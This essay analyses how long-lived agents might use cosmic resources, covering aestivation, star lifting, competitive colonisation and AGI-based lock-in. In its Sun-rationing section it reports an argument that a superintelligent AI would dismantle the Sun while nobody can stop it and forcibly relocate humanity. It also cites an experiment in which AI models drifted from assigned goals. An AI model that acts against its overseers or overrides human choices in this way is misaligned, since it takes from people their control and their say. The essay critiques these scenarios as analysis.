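Pausing spares an agent from impatience, but it can still be destroyed while it waits. As the universe cools, the amount of computing the agent can do grows as e^(Ht). If it discounts the future at a yearly rate r for any reason, including the risk of destruction, the value of that computing shrinks as e^(−rt). An agent that values every computation equally should therefore wait only if r is less than H, which is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, or 1 in 14 billion. A yearly risk of destruction of 1 in 100,000 is low enough for 1,000-year plans but more than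 100,000 times too high to justify this wait.

Sandberg and Armstrong propose keeping backups. In earlier work, they showed that an agent can have a nonzero chance of surviving forever if its number of copies grows with the logarithm of time. Backups work against cosmic rays and small meteorites, which hit one copy at a time. They help much less against an enemy who hunts down every copy or a design flaw that all the copies share.

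### Why computing can't be free

Even an agent that used only reversible computation would have to deal with hardware errors. Suppose a memory stores each bit as a particle on one side or the other of an energy barrier of height E_b. Heat will sometimes knock the particle over the barrier, with a probability proportional to e^(−E_b/kT). Quantum tunnelling can also take it through the barrier, even at very low temperatures.

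As Bennett noted, the computer must erase the record of each error it corrects. Moving these records into spare memory only delays the cost.

Larger and heavier bits are less prone to errors. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a supercluster could store about 10⁶⁹ bits, each so heavy that tunnelling would almost never flip it. Repairs could then be very rare, but the agent would still need some, because over 10⁶⁵ years even solid matter flows like a liquid. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Sandberg still expected error correction to use more energy than anything else in the long run.

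### When the agent should wake up

The sky will not get colder than the de Sitter temperature, so an agent gains nothing by waiting once the sky has reached it. If the sky kept getting colder forever, the agent might never have a reason to stop waiting. Sandberg and colleagues say the sky will reach the de Sitter temperature in about 1.4 × 10¹² years, although their formula gives closer to 1.0 × 10¹² with the expansion rate they use elsewhere.

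They also suggest an earlier time to wake, about 270 billion years from now, when the sky cools to 10⁻⁸ K. Below that temperature, tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable.

The agent's own waste heat also limits how cold it can get. A civilisation the size of a supercluster that used one watt would settle at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ K, far above the de Sitter temperature. Its temperature rises as the fourth root of its power, so cutting its power by a factor of 10,000 makes it ten times colder and gives it ten times as many erasures from the same energy. The table applies this to an agent that converts all the ordinary matter in a supercluster into energy. The temperatures and powers come from Sandberg and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from these using the Landauer limit.

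| Working temperature | Power | Time to use up the store | Bits erased | Gain over 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | any | any | 10⁸⁵ | 1 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 6 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ | 400,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 300 million |
| near 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

(For the second row, the authors give 10⁸⁰ erasures, but their own formula gives 10⁹⁰.)

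To get the full factor of 10³⁰, the agent would have to keep computing long after the last black holes had evaporated, pausing for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure. If protons decay after about 10³⁴ years, the realistic gain is closer to a factor of a million, which would require waiting only about 180 billion years.

### The reply from the physics of computation

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’*, argued that most of this waiting is unnecessary. Charles Bennett, an IBM physicist, helped found the theory of reversible computing. Robin Hanson is an economist and Jess Riedel is a physicist. They summarised the argument before criticising it, and Sandberg confirmed that their summary was fair.

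Any system below its maximum entropy can absorb the entropy of an erased bit, although Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation. Erasing one bit always uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of that radiation.

For example, suppose an agent has two one-kilogram blocks of iron in an insulated box, one at 600 K and the other at 300 K, and each block takes 450 joules to warm by one kelvin. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cooler block. When it has finished, both blocks are at 450 K. Their total entropy has risen by

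450 × ln(450² / (600 × 300)) ≈ 53 joules per kelvin

which is the entropy of about 5.5 × 10²⁴ erased bits. The temperature of space doesn't appear anywhere in this sum.

Acting early doesn't change the total number of bits the agent can erase. Both blocks are still warm afterwards, so the agent can later run an engine between them and the cold sky. It can then erase exactly 5.5 × 10²⁴ fewer bits than if it had left the blocks alone, which is the number it erased by acting early.

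Bennett and colleagues built a simple model in which waiting does help, but it requires a reservoir that, unlike real ones, can supply huge amounts of work but can't absorb entropy. They conclude that an agent has no reason to delay until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach, so that none of it wastes negentropy, and used that matter until it is all at equilibrium. The present universe, with its hot stars, cold planets and unburnt hydrogen, is very far from that state.

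In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post on the paper, Hanson (2019) compares using negentropy now to withdrawing money from a savings account that has no "penalty for early withdrawal". He agrees that computing slowly saves negentropy, since the amount each operation uses up is roughly inversely proportional to the time it takes. But an agent that wants to run slowly should start soon.

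Bennett and colleagues also correct Sandberg and colleagues' claim that cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings wastes energy. An ideal refrigerator uses negentropy to create the temperature difference, but its owner can recover the negentropy later by letting the computer warm up again. An agent that wants a cold computer to reduce errors therefore doesn't have to wait for the universe to cool.

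### When waiting does pay

Once all of an agent's matter is at the same temperature, it can only get more work by letting heat flow out to the colder sky. In this case, Bennett and colleagues agree that patience pays. Suppose the agent's reservoir has a constant heat capacity C, and R is its temperature divided by that of the sky. For each joule that leaves a reservoir at temperature T_R, an ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R into work, where T is the temperature of the sky. Adding this up as the reservoir cools all the way to T gives the total work:

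W = CT(R − 1 − ln R)

Each erasure costs kT ln 2, so the number of bits the agent can erase is

N = (C / k ln 2)(R − 1 − ln R)

For a reservoir at 300 K and a sky at 3 K, R is 100 and the bracket is about 94. If the agent waits until the sky is at 0.03 K, which takes about 64 billion years by the cooling formula above, R is 10,000 and the bracket is about 9,990. With a kilogram of iron as the reservoir, waiting raises the number of bits the agent can erase from roughly 4 × 10²⁷ to roughly 5 × 10²⁹.

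Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy strategy with a patient one. A greedy agent uses any temperature difference as soon as it appears. It gets its 94 units at once, which cools the reservoir to 3 K, and then acts again each time the sky cools a little further. If it acts ten times as the sky cools from 3 K to 0.03 K, at equal temperature ratios, it gets about 1.2 more units in total. If it acts a hundred times, it gets about 0.1. Each step yields an amount proportional to the square of the temperature change, so a larger number of smaller steps produces less in total. The patient agent waits until the sky reaches 0.03 K and gets all 9,990 units.

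### Putting the sky in a box

But Bennett and colleagues describe a way to keep working at this stage. The agent uses spare matter to build a large insulated box that is empty except for background radiation. This radiation starts at 3 K and is a finite reservoir that the agent controls. The agent runs an engine between its warm matter and the box, and the box takes in the entropy of the erased bits. When the box and the matter reach the same temperature, the agent builds another box.

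This removes the reason to wait because the agent keeps its heat. The agent can never reuse heat it releases into the open sky, but a joule it releases into a box allows up to 3.5 × 10²² erasures at 3 K and is still available later. Against a sky at the de Sitter temperature, a joule allows about 4 × 10⁵² erasures, so using it once beforehand makes almost no difference to the final total.

A box would have to be tens of kilometres across to absorb the entropy from one joule's worth of erasures without warming much, because a cubic metre of today's background radiation holds only about two billion bits of entropy. It would also have to keep its heat in for hundreds of billions of years. Bennett and colleagues say they have not worked out the ultimate limits of insulation, the effects of the finite size of atoms, or how slowly heat would flow once photons became scarce. They are unsure whether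 waiting would still bring any benefit in a more realistic model.

### Whether the original authors answered

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not seem to have published an answer to Bennett and colleagues. Two years before that reply, Sandberg and Ćirković had accepted in their FAQ that a store of negentropy could be used for erasures at any temperature. They wrote that aestivation would be "pointless" if such stores occurred naturally, but they knew of none. Bennett and colleagues in effect answer that these stores are everywhere, because any two things at different temperatures can serve as one.

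Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Where are the aliens?*, presented the hypothesis to their podcast audience as Sandberg's answer to the Fermi paradox. In April 2019, a note was added to their page that a new paper "strongly disputed" it. In a 2024 interview with Clearer Thinking, Sandberg explained that a computer can swap an unwanted bit for a known zero without using energy, until it runs out of blank memory. His explanation is consistent with the physics in the reply, though he wasn't discussing the reply.

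Bennett and colleagues have the better argument on the thermodynamics. An agent doesn't need to stay dormant through the warm era. But if it wants the most computation in total, and the cold sky turns out to be usable, it should still do most of its erasing late, when each joule of stored heat allows the most erasure. Until then, it can compute using whatever negentropy it has, provided it doesn't let heat escape into the open sky.

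### Taking control of matter early

The reply also changes what an agent should do first. Sandberg and colleagues already expected it to expand early, because the universe's expansion will carry most matter out of reach. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that other galaxy clusters will be unreachable within a few hundred billion years. Bennett and colleagues add a reason to take even cold, inert matter that no engine could run on. Such matter would be useless as a source of work in a universe that didn't expand, but in ours the agent can build boxes from it. Their argument applies to any activity that uses up negentropy, so an agent that wanted to build galaxy-sized sculptures would have the same incentive.

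Stars are a problem for such an agent because they irreversibly radiate heat into space. Radiating away 0.07% of a star's mass is a small loss if the agent can turn mass entirely into energy. If it can only use fusion, the Sun will radiate more than a tenth of its usable energy over its lifetime, which gives the agent a much stronger reason to put it out. Bennett and colleagues hope that a powerful civilisation would keep a few stars alight as public art.

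This matters to anyone else who needs the starlight. In *A small step for machinekind?*, written a few months after the reply, Sandberg imagines a trade in which groups with short-term goals use the universe while the stars shine, and patient groups use it in the cold era trillions of years later. A sleeping agent could agree to this and lose little, as long as its neighbours didn't use up too much or send out probes. An agent that follows Bennett and colleagues' reasoning would give up more, because it has uses for the matter now, and any rivals have the same reason to take it first. Hanson also doubts that an owner could sleep safely, since it would have to stay fairly active to watch for and respond to attacks.

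## Whether long-lived machines would ration the Sun or race to use it

A burning star constantly uses up fuel that its owner could save. Star lifting would slow this loss by removing gas from the star's surface, which lowers the pressure in its core and makes its hydrogen burn more slowly. SC2_Alexandros (2025), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, argued that any superintelligent AI planning over billions of years would almost certainly do this to the Sun, even if its makers had told it to preserve humanity. LessWrong's moderators judged the post slightly below their standard for new users, but its steps are explicit enough to check.

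The Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core in about five billion years and then destroy the Earth. A lighter Sun would last much longer, perhaps 10¹¹ or 10¹² years, but it would be so dim that the Earth would freeze. According to the argument, the AI would therefore have to move everyone into artificial habitats, replace them with descendants who use less energy, or cut their numbers and freedom. SC2_Alexandros expects the AI to act early, while nobody can stop it, and adds that its goals would probably drift in the meantime.

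### How much longer a lighter Sun would last

The post takes a star's luminosity L, the power it gives off as light, to depend on its mass M as

L ∝ M^3.5

A star's lifetime is roughly its fuel divided by its burn rate, so it is proportional to mass over luminosity, M/L. Since L is roughly proportional to M^3.5, lifetime is proportional to M^(−2.5). Halving the mass therefore cuts the output by a factor of 2^3.5, about 11, and lengthens the life by a factor of 2^2.5, about 5.7.

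SC2_Alexandros gives this exponent for stars of 2 to 20 solar masses, a range that excludes the Sun. *Stochastic microhertz gravitational radiation from stellar convection* (2014) uses a textbook exponent of 4.5 for stars between half and twice the Sun's mass. *Interrelated Main-Sequence Mass-Luminosity, Mass-Radius and Mass-Effective Temperature Relations* (2018) fits measurements of 509 stars and finds exponents of about 5.7 near the Sun's mass and 4.6 at slightly lower masses.

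| Relation used | Half-mass star is dimmer by | and lasts longer by |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3.5, as in the post | 11 times | 5.7 times |
| Exponent of 4.5 | 23 times | 11 times |
| Fits to measured stars | 30 times | 15 times |

The better figures, which seem to help the argument, all compare stars born with different masses. The Sun, however, is already 4.6 billion years old, and taking gas off its surface would not remove the helium that has built up in its core.

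For its model of the Sun, the post cites *Lazarus Stars*, which it lists under Ćirković's name but which is by Scoggins and Kipping (2022). The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Scoggins and Kipping calculated how fast someone would have to remove mass from it to cancel the brightening and keep the Earth's sunlight constant, which is quite different from a frozen Earth.

How much longer the Sun would last depends on where the gas removed from it goes. If the gas stays in a close orbit around the Sun, the Earth's orbit doesn't change, so the Sun's output has to stay fixed to keep the Earth's sunlight constant. If the gas leaves the solar system, the Sun's pull weakens and the Earth drifts outwards. The Earth's distance is then inversely proportional to the Sun's mass, M, so the sunlight reaching the Earth is proportional to LM², where L is the Sun's output, and the Sun can be a little brighter.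 Scoggins and Kipping found that the Sun would burn hydrogen in its core for 10 billion extra years in the first case and 6 billion in the second. Machines would have to remove about 2 × 10¹⁹ kg of gas a year, or 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, which would use between 0.03% and 3% of the Sun's power.

They estimated this from models of ordinary stars with different masses and ages, and they acknowledge that the core of a lifted star would differ from that of a naturally light one. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, instead simulated the Sun losing 5 × 10¹⁹ kg every year. Hydrogen burning in the core lasts only 0.4 billion years longer, but the Earth has another 9.2 billion years in the zone where liquid water is possible, compared with 1.7 billion if nobody intervenes. The amount of gas to remove is also uncertain. Harry's simulation removes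 13% of the Sun, while Martin Beech estimated, as reported in *Starry Messages* (2010), that keeping the Sun's brightness constant would require removing about 60%.

So star lifting can help people on Earth for billions of years. The conflict that SC2_Alexandros describes arises only if the agent wants the Sun to last for trillions. Scoggins and Kipping suggest that a civilisation could lift gas ten times as fast and turn the Sun into a red dwarf, the smallest kind of star, with a tenth of its present mass. Such a star burns for about 5 trillion years. Feeding the stored gas back in and taking out the heavier elements could extend that to about 50 trillion. But the star would shine with about a thousandth of the Sun's light, so a planet would have to orbit about thirty times closer than the Earth does to stay warm.

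### Whether slow energy is worth more

SC2_Alexandros also claims that energy is worth more when it arrives slowly. A dim Sun would let computers run colder and erase more bits per joule. The post describes dimming the Sun to 1–10% of its present output as an extremely attractive trade.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out how much colder a computer around a star could get. A Dyson swarm, a mass of orbiting collectors that captures a star's light, has to radiate away all the energy it takes in. It settles at a temperature proportional to (L/A)^(1/4), where A is its radiating area. The number of bits it can erase each second is about

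r = (4/3) L / (kT ln 2)

for a swarm much cooler than the star. If the star's output falls 100-fold, T falls by a factor of 3.2. Each joule then erases 3.2 times as many bits, but the swarm erases 32 times fewer bits per second.

An agent could make the same saving per joule by giving the swarm 100 times as much radiating surface and leaving the star alone. To go from 300 K to 3 K with the same radiators, it would have to cut its power by a factor of 100 million. Slow energy is therefore worth more, but much less than the post implies. Nor does the agent gain by waiting for a colder sky, so long as it does not let its heat escape. (The post has the sky slowly warming, when in fact it is cooling.)

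Wright's analysis does support rationing in another way. A swarm cannot store starlight for long, because the accumulated energy would soon be enough to tear it apart, so hydrogen is a much better store. If an agent has no use for most of the Sun's power today, it can remove gas from the Sun, dimming it and saving fuel that would otherwise be wasted. The case for doing this is weak if the agent can use all the power now for purposes that matter as much as its later ones.

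### Whether warm bodies are a serious waste

The post puts the power used by eight billion people at about 10¹³ watts and suggests that, over cosmic timescales, this could amount to destroying the computing potential of entire star systems. At Dyson's figure of 200 watts each, their bodies give off only 1.6 × 10¹² watts, so the estimate is high if it counts only their bodies. Even so, 10¹³ watts is 1 part in 38 trillion of the Sun's output, which over a trillion years adds up to less than ten days of present sunlight. At this rate, people would take about 3 × 10²⁴ years to use as much energy as fusing all the Sun's hydrogen could release.

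Keeping the planet around them warm takes far more energy, though still only about half a billionth of the Sun's light.

If a very literal agent's only goal were to make the human species last as long as physically possible, it would want a tiny population that used as little energy as possible, because every joule used now would be missing at the end. If its goal were the largest total number of years lived, it would want to replace warm bodies with cold computers, as under Dyson's plan. SC2_Alexandros is right that these goals would be dangerous, but the danger comes from caring about only one quantity. An agent that gave even a little weight to people as they are could spare the energy to keep them.

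A long-lived agent would have no need to hurry. The Sun uses up about 1 part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year. If the agent spent a thousand years asking people what they wanted before using the Sun, about 1 part in 70 million of the hydrogen would burn in that time.

### Whether moving people would be a catastrophe

SC2_Alexandros calls the forced removal of people to habitats an existential catastrophe, a term that usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. Moving to comfortable habitats is neither, and for some people it might begin a much longer future. The Earth will become uninhabitable within about a billion years if nobody intervenes, so people who want their descendants to survive will eventually have to move or change the solar system.

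Many people would refuse to leave, though. An agent that moved them by force would seriously wrong them and destroy most of the living world they left behind. If it also took away their say over everything that happened afterwards, that could be an existential catastrophe, even if the habitats were excellent.

An agent could probably avoid moving anyone. Harry proposes blocking out the ageing Sun with a giant shade and lighting the Earth with a laser array. Fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets would power the lasers. He calculates that these planets hold 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules of suitable fuel, enough to replace the Earth's sunlight for 9.1 quadrillion years. The array could also light the Earth if someone had turned the Sun into a red dwarf.

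The engineering is far beyond what people can build. Harry also warns that if the shade failed while the Sun was a red giant, life on Earth would die within hours. And people who lived under an artificial sun would depend completely on whoever ran it. But the proposal shows that the Earth would not have to freeze under a dimmer Sun, so the post's list of options is incomplete.

### Why competing colonists might burn everything

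The discussion so far has assumed that a single agent owns the Sun. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) considers what happens when many groups compete for unclaimed stars. In his model, colonists travel between "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis, then launches "seeds", which may be tiny machines or large ships, towards other oases. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive takes it. Colonists also differ in what they want and pass their preferences on to their descendants.

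His argument then runs as follows:

1. Some colonists spend more of their resources than others on spreading quickly.
2. They reach new oases first, so their descendants make up a growing share of the frontier.
3. Any colony at the frontier that has resources to spare could use them to send faster seeds or to launch sooner.
4. Sooner or later some colony does this, and its descendants pull ahead of colonies that used the spare resources for something else.
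5. After many generations, the only colonists left at the frontier are those that spend everything they can on moving forward.

Suppose that a colony launches N seeds and that, on average, one in every A survives the journey. Each colony then has G = N/A successful offspring. If a generation covers a distance x in a time T, competition pushes colonists towards the highest speed x/T that keeps G at 1 or more. A colony that launches 1,000 seeds, of which one in ten survives, has 100 successful offspring. A rival that launches 1,000 much faster seeds, of which one in a thousand survives, has only one, but that one is further ahead. At the frontier, the loss of seeds in flight therefore cancels out the growth at each oasis.

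Hardier seeds are also extremely valuable. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives a journey, and seeds fail at a steady rate per light year. If a better design halves the failure rate, one in a million survives. A colony should be willing to use up to a million times as many resources to make each seed of the better design.

This competition favours an unusual kind of impatience. In Hanson's model of a steadily advancing wave of colonists, they discount the returns on an investment only if those returns come too late to help them keep up with the wave. Someone who stays at home to run a star efficiently for a trillion years falls too far behind to catch up.

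In Hanson's model, competing colonists waste whatever they can use quickly but may leave most stars alone. He compares this to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the thick tree trunks standing. Enclosing a star or mining it for gas might take too long to be worthwhile for a colonist trying to stay at the frontier. Hanson proposed this partly to explain why the sky looks so unused.

### Taylor's case for taking the Sun apart

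Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to a different conclusion in *On Eating the Sun*, a short essay from January 2025. She expects advanced AI to turn at least half of the Sun's mass into computers and other machines, probably within 10,000 years. The AI she describes would want the Sun mainly as building material, because the physical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the energy it contains, nearly all of which is in its mass.

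Taylor considers two cases. If the AI systems coordinate, they act much like a single agent. They might be cautious about choices that are hard to reverse, but she thinks they would still take the Sun apart, since they could later turn the machines into something else. If they don't coordinate, groups with more machines and better technology have an advantage, so each group has a strong incentive to use the Sun quickly. This race might continue until one group wins or the strongest groups start to cooperate.

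Her date looks too early for a group that relies on sunlight. By Scoggins and Kipping's lower estimate of the energy needed, lifting half the Sun's mass would use all of its present output for about 16 million years. Doing it in 10,000 years would require more than 1,600 times that output. Fusion could in principle supply the energy, because a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough to lift about 3,000 kilograms of gas. The builders would still need a vast number of reactors, and even small losses would heat the inner planets severely.

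Turning the Sun's gas into machines may also use up fuel that a patient agent would want to save. The Sun is almost entirely hydrogen and helium, so anyone who wanted carbon or silicon for hardware would have to make most of it by fusion. Taylor's coordinated regime therefore has a good reason to collect the gas and keep it, but a weaker reason to convert most of it at once.

Another difference is that the rivals in Taylor's essay need computing power to defeat each other near the Sun, while the colonists in Hanson's model need to reach the next star first. A wave of colonists moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about a million years, so a colony that spent 16 million years dismantling its star, using the star's own light for power, would be far too late to compete. Dismantling a star would be worthwhile for Hanson's colonists only if they had a much faster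 method.

### How much a race would really use up

The waste in Hanson's model comes from many short journeys, with a new round of selection at each stop. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers probes that can cross the space between galaxies in one trip. Such a race has few generations, and extra resources soon stop helping because a probe close to the speed of light can't go much faster, and above a certain speed, collisions with dust and gas would destroy it.

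Sandberg's formula implies that the mass of the solar system alone could provide both the probes and the energy to send about 50,000 tonnes to each of 10²² stars at 96% of the speed of light. He expects heavy waste mainly if most probes are likely to fail, or if rivals that have reached the top speed launch huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of winning.

Sandberg also finds that racers can gain by delaying. On a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises a probe's speed by one part in a billion. Gathering nearby matter before setting off may also help. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe directly to a target 200 light years away, which it reaches after 240 years. A weaker rival first collects material from nearby stars, then launches a faster probe that arrives after 214 years. This gives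 rivals a reason to claim the Sun and nearby stars early, even if they don't need to burn much of them immediately.

Ten years after his first paper, Hanson described a less barren outcome in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), in which a few colonists stay behind when the others leave. Competition at the frontier selects against this only weakly, because staying behind takes just a small share of each colony's resources. Those who stay can build up their settlement until an invader would spend more resources conquering it than it would gain. Long after the frontier has passed, most of the settled region could belong to them, and they could live in almost any way they liked. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his whole set of assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

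A colonist can also carry its other goals as instructions to follow later. If the extra data slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how far any colonist can go, so such small delays cannot add up to much. Colonists that intend to save the stars, or to leave some to others, could therefore keep up with colonists that care only about spreading.

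### When scarcity leads to saving and when it leads to racing

An agent saves a scarce resource when it expects to use it later itself. A single secure owner of the Sun would have good reason to keep spare hydrogen unburned, and could do this slowly and with care for anyone living nearby. If its hold on the Sun is insecure, a rival may get whatever it saves. The more patient the agent is, the more it stands to lose by holding back, because a rival that takes the Sun also takes the agent's whole future supply.

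Ownership can become secure without a world government. Sandberg assumes that nobody would attack a settled star, because the defenders could destroy its resources before losing them. Under that assumption, rivals race to claim stars, and each can then ration what it holds. If attack is easy, they have to keep using resources for weapons and defence. If they are still spreading to unclaimed stars through many short hops, they have to use resources to travel faster. These cases leave very different amounts for later, even though resources are equally scarce in all of them.

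A race for the Sun's energy would also affect an agent that wants to spare the Earth. A competitor would give up very little by leaving the planet its sunlight, so competition alone doesn't force anyone to take it. But an agent that cares only about winning has no reason to leave even that little unless someone can force it to.

Any agreement about how much of the stars to save, and for whom, would have to be in force before the first ships leave. Hanson argues that while the society around the Sun is still growing and inventing quickly, it can catch and overpower colonists who leave without permission. Once its growth slows and the colonists are far enough away, threats and rewards from home no longer reach them in time to matter. In an email of March 1998, Hanson wrote that the effort needed to catch people who have slipped ahead of the frontier rises roughly exponentially with their lead.

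## An institution built to keep its goals for trillions of years

An agreement to save part of the stars, or to leave the Earth its sunlight, is useful only if the parties still want to honour it when the time comes, which for a very long-lived agent could be a trillion years later. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research group Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that machines could keep pursuing a goal for that long. They call it lock-in when an important feature of the long-run future is quite uncertain before a certain time and much less uncertain afterwards.

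They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Given AGI, they make three assertions:

1. People could preserve detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build an institution out of AGI systems that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped it or the values themselves required it to stop.
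3. Such an institution could last for millions of years or more, and perhaps trillions, if most of the leading powers founded it together and gave it the means to defend itself.

These are claims about what is feasible, and the report has little to say about whether anyone would want to do it.

### Storing a goal without errors

A written constitution doesn't preserve its writers' judgement about new cases. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology, for example. Finnveden and colleagues would instead store whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AGI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Such a mind could hold a goal as loose as "always do what this group of people would have wanted". The method could therefore give humans a permanent role in decisions as easily as it could exclude them.

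A computer can keep a stored mind free of errors because each bit has only two possible values. The simplest way is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. Suppose a file holds a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits), each copy of a bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and the computer resets the copies once a day. With five copies, a given bit is reset to the wrong value only if at least three of its copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 10 × (10⁻¹¹)³, or 10⁻³².

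| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits in the file after a trillion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | about half, so nothing is left |
| 3 | about 900 million |
| 5 | probably none (3% chance of an error) |
| 7 | almost certainly none (1 in a trillion chance of an error) |

More efficient codes need much less duplication. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

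All these methods need digital information. An agent that took up Dyson's idea of analogue life would lose this protection.

### How many backups an agent needs to last forever

Voting deals with scattered errors, but an earthquake can destroy every copy in a building, so the agent also needs complete backups in different places. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how fast the number of backups has to grow.

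Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing each year, and the survivors replace any losses before the next year. The chance that all N copies fail in the same year is 0.01ᴺ. If N never changes, this risk stays the same every year, so the agent will eventually lose everything. To have a chance of lasting forever, it has to add copies fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. One schedule that works is

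N = 2 ln t / ln 100

where t is the number of years since the start. The risk in year t is then 1/t², and the sum of 1/t² over all years is finite. Under this schedule, N is also the base-10 logarithm of t, so the agent needs only 12 copies after 10¹² years.

The agent can't keep a fraction of a copy, so suppose it rounds up. It then keeps one copy for the first ten years, two until year 100, three until year 1,000, and so on. Its chance of lasting forever is about 90%, and nearly all the risk comes in the first decade. If it starts with two copies, the chance is about 99%. But if it adds copies only half as fast as the formula requires, the risk in year t is 1/t. These risks add up to infinity, so the agent is certain to fail eventually.

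An agent that only wants to last a trillion years doesn't need a growing number. Seven copies give it a 99% chance.

### When the copies do not fail independently

The agent needs more copies if some of them could be destroyed together, perhaps because they orbit the same unstable star. In a simple model by Sandberg and Armstrong, a fixed fraction of the copies always survive or fail together. If that fraction is half, the agent needs 22 copies to be as safe as with 12 independent ones. Large collections might also attract attackers, but even if the agent had to square the number of copies to compensate, it would need only 144 after a trillion years.

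The greater danger is an event that destroys every copy at once, because no number of backups reduces that risk. If such an event has a 1 in a billion chance of happening each year, the agent's chance of lasting a trillion years is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk has to be below about 1 in 1.4 trillion.

Some of these shared risks come from the backup system itself, such as a fault in the software that detects lost copies. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent systems to manage the copies, and further systems to replace any manager that fails. They expect that the main danger will before long be outside events that affect every copy, and after that more backups would not help.

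Spreading the copies out makes their failures more independent, but it also slows repairs. Suppose news of a loss takes a century to arrive and the replacement takes another century to get there. At a 1% yearly risk, each copy has an 87% chance of failing in those 200 years, and 12 copies have an 18% chance of all failing. To bring each copy's risk over 200 years back down to 1%, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000.

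### How much slow drift adds up to

An institution's values can drift for a trillion years without its goals changing completely, if the drift is slow enough. A change of 10⁻¹⁵ a year adds up to 10⁻³, or one part in a thousand, over 10¹² years if every change pushes in the same direction. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the typical total is only about 10⁻⁹.

Goals may also change suddenly, for example when an agent rewrites its own software. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI making a billion changes to itself is effectively guaranteed to go wrong unless it proves that each change is correct. If each change had a one in a million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals would survive all billion changes would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴. For a 99% chance,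 the risk per change would have to be no more than 1 in 100 billion.

The risk of goal drift therefore depends more on how much the agent learns and alters itself than on how many years pass. An agent that was inactive for most of a trillion years might drift very little.

### Bringing back the original judge

Error correction can't prevent drift that comes from learning. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues think the same might be true of AGI. In that case, new experience could shift an agent's values even if its hardware worked perfectly.

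The main proposed remedy is to consult the original mind that the institution's founders stored. In a difficult case, the institution starts a fresh copy of that mind, gives it the relevant information, and asks for a ruling. It can also start several copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions. Other AI systems do the everyday work, and the institution often resets them to a state it has already tested. Where a job requires long experience, supervisors with less exposure to the same information check the results.

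In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. He and Fin Moorhouse also suggest, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of a perfectly loyal model.

Fresh copies help with what *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls evaluator drift, a change over time in the standards for judging a system's updates. If the judges' standards change along with everyone else's, nobody notices, but a judge restored from storage still has the old standards.

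But the judge has to learn about the case from someone, and whoever briefs it may have drifted. An experiment on AI models from 2024 and 2025 shows how this could matter. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told the models to maximize profit for a simulated hedge fund, then pressured them to cut emissions instead. All the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted, and showed them its record. Several models that had kept to the goal on their own now drifted too. Across the main tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

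In another version, the older model was first given the temporary aim of cutting emissions and then failed to switch back to profit. Most of the newer models that took over recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the green shares they had inherited. An institution could likewise keep serving an old aim through its past investments, even if its current decision-makers understood the right one.

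These runs were short and the models were far less capable than the AGI in Finnveden and colleagues' proposal, so we can't infer from them how often a restored judge would be misled. Using several judges would reduce the risk if their information came from different sources, because a majority vote removes random differences between judges but not a mistake they all share.

Finnveden and colleagues also describe a last resort. An institution that feared drift enough could avoid any argument that seemed to change its systems' values, or stop all progress in philosophy and technology. This might work for millions of years on Earth. But an agent that wants to last for trillions of years has to leave Earth and eventually find new sources of energy, so it can't stop learning too early.

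### Goals that the agent has to reinterpret

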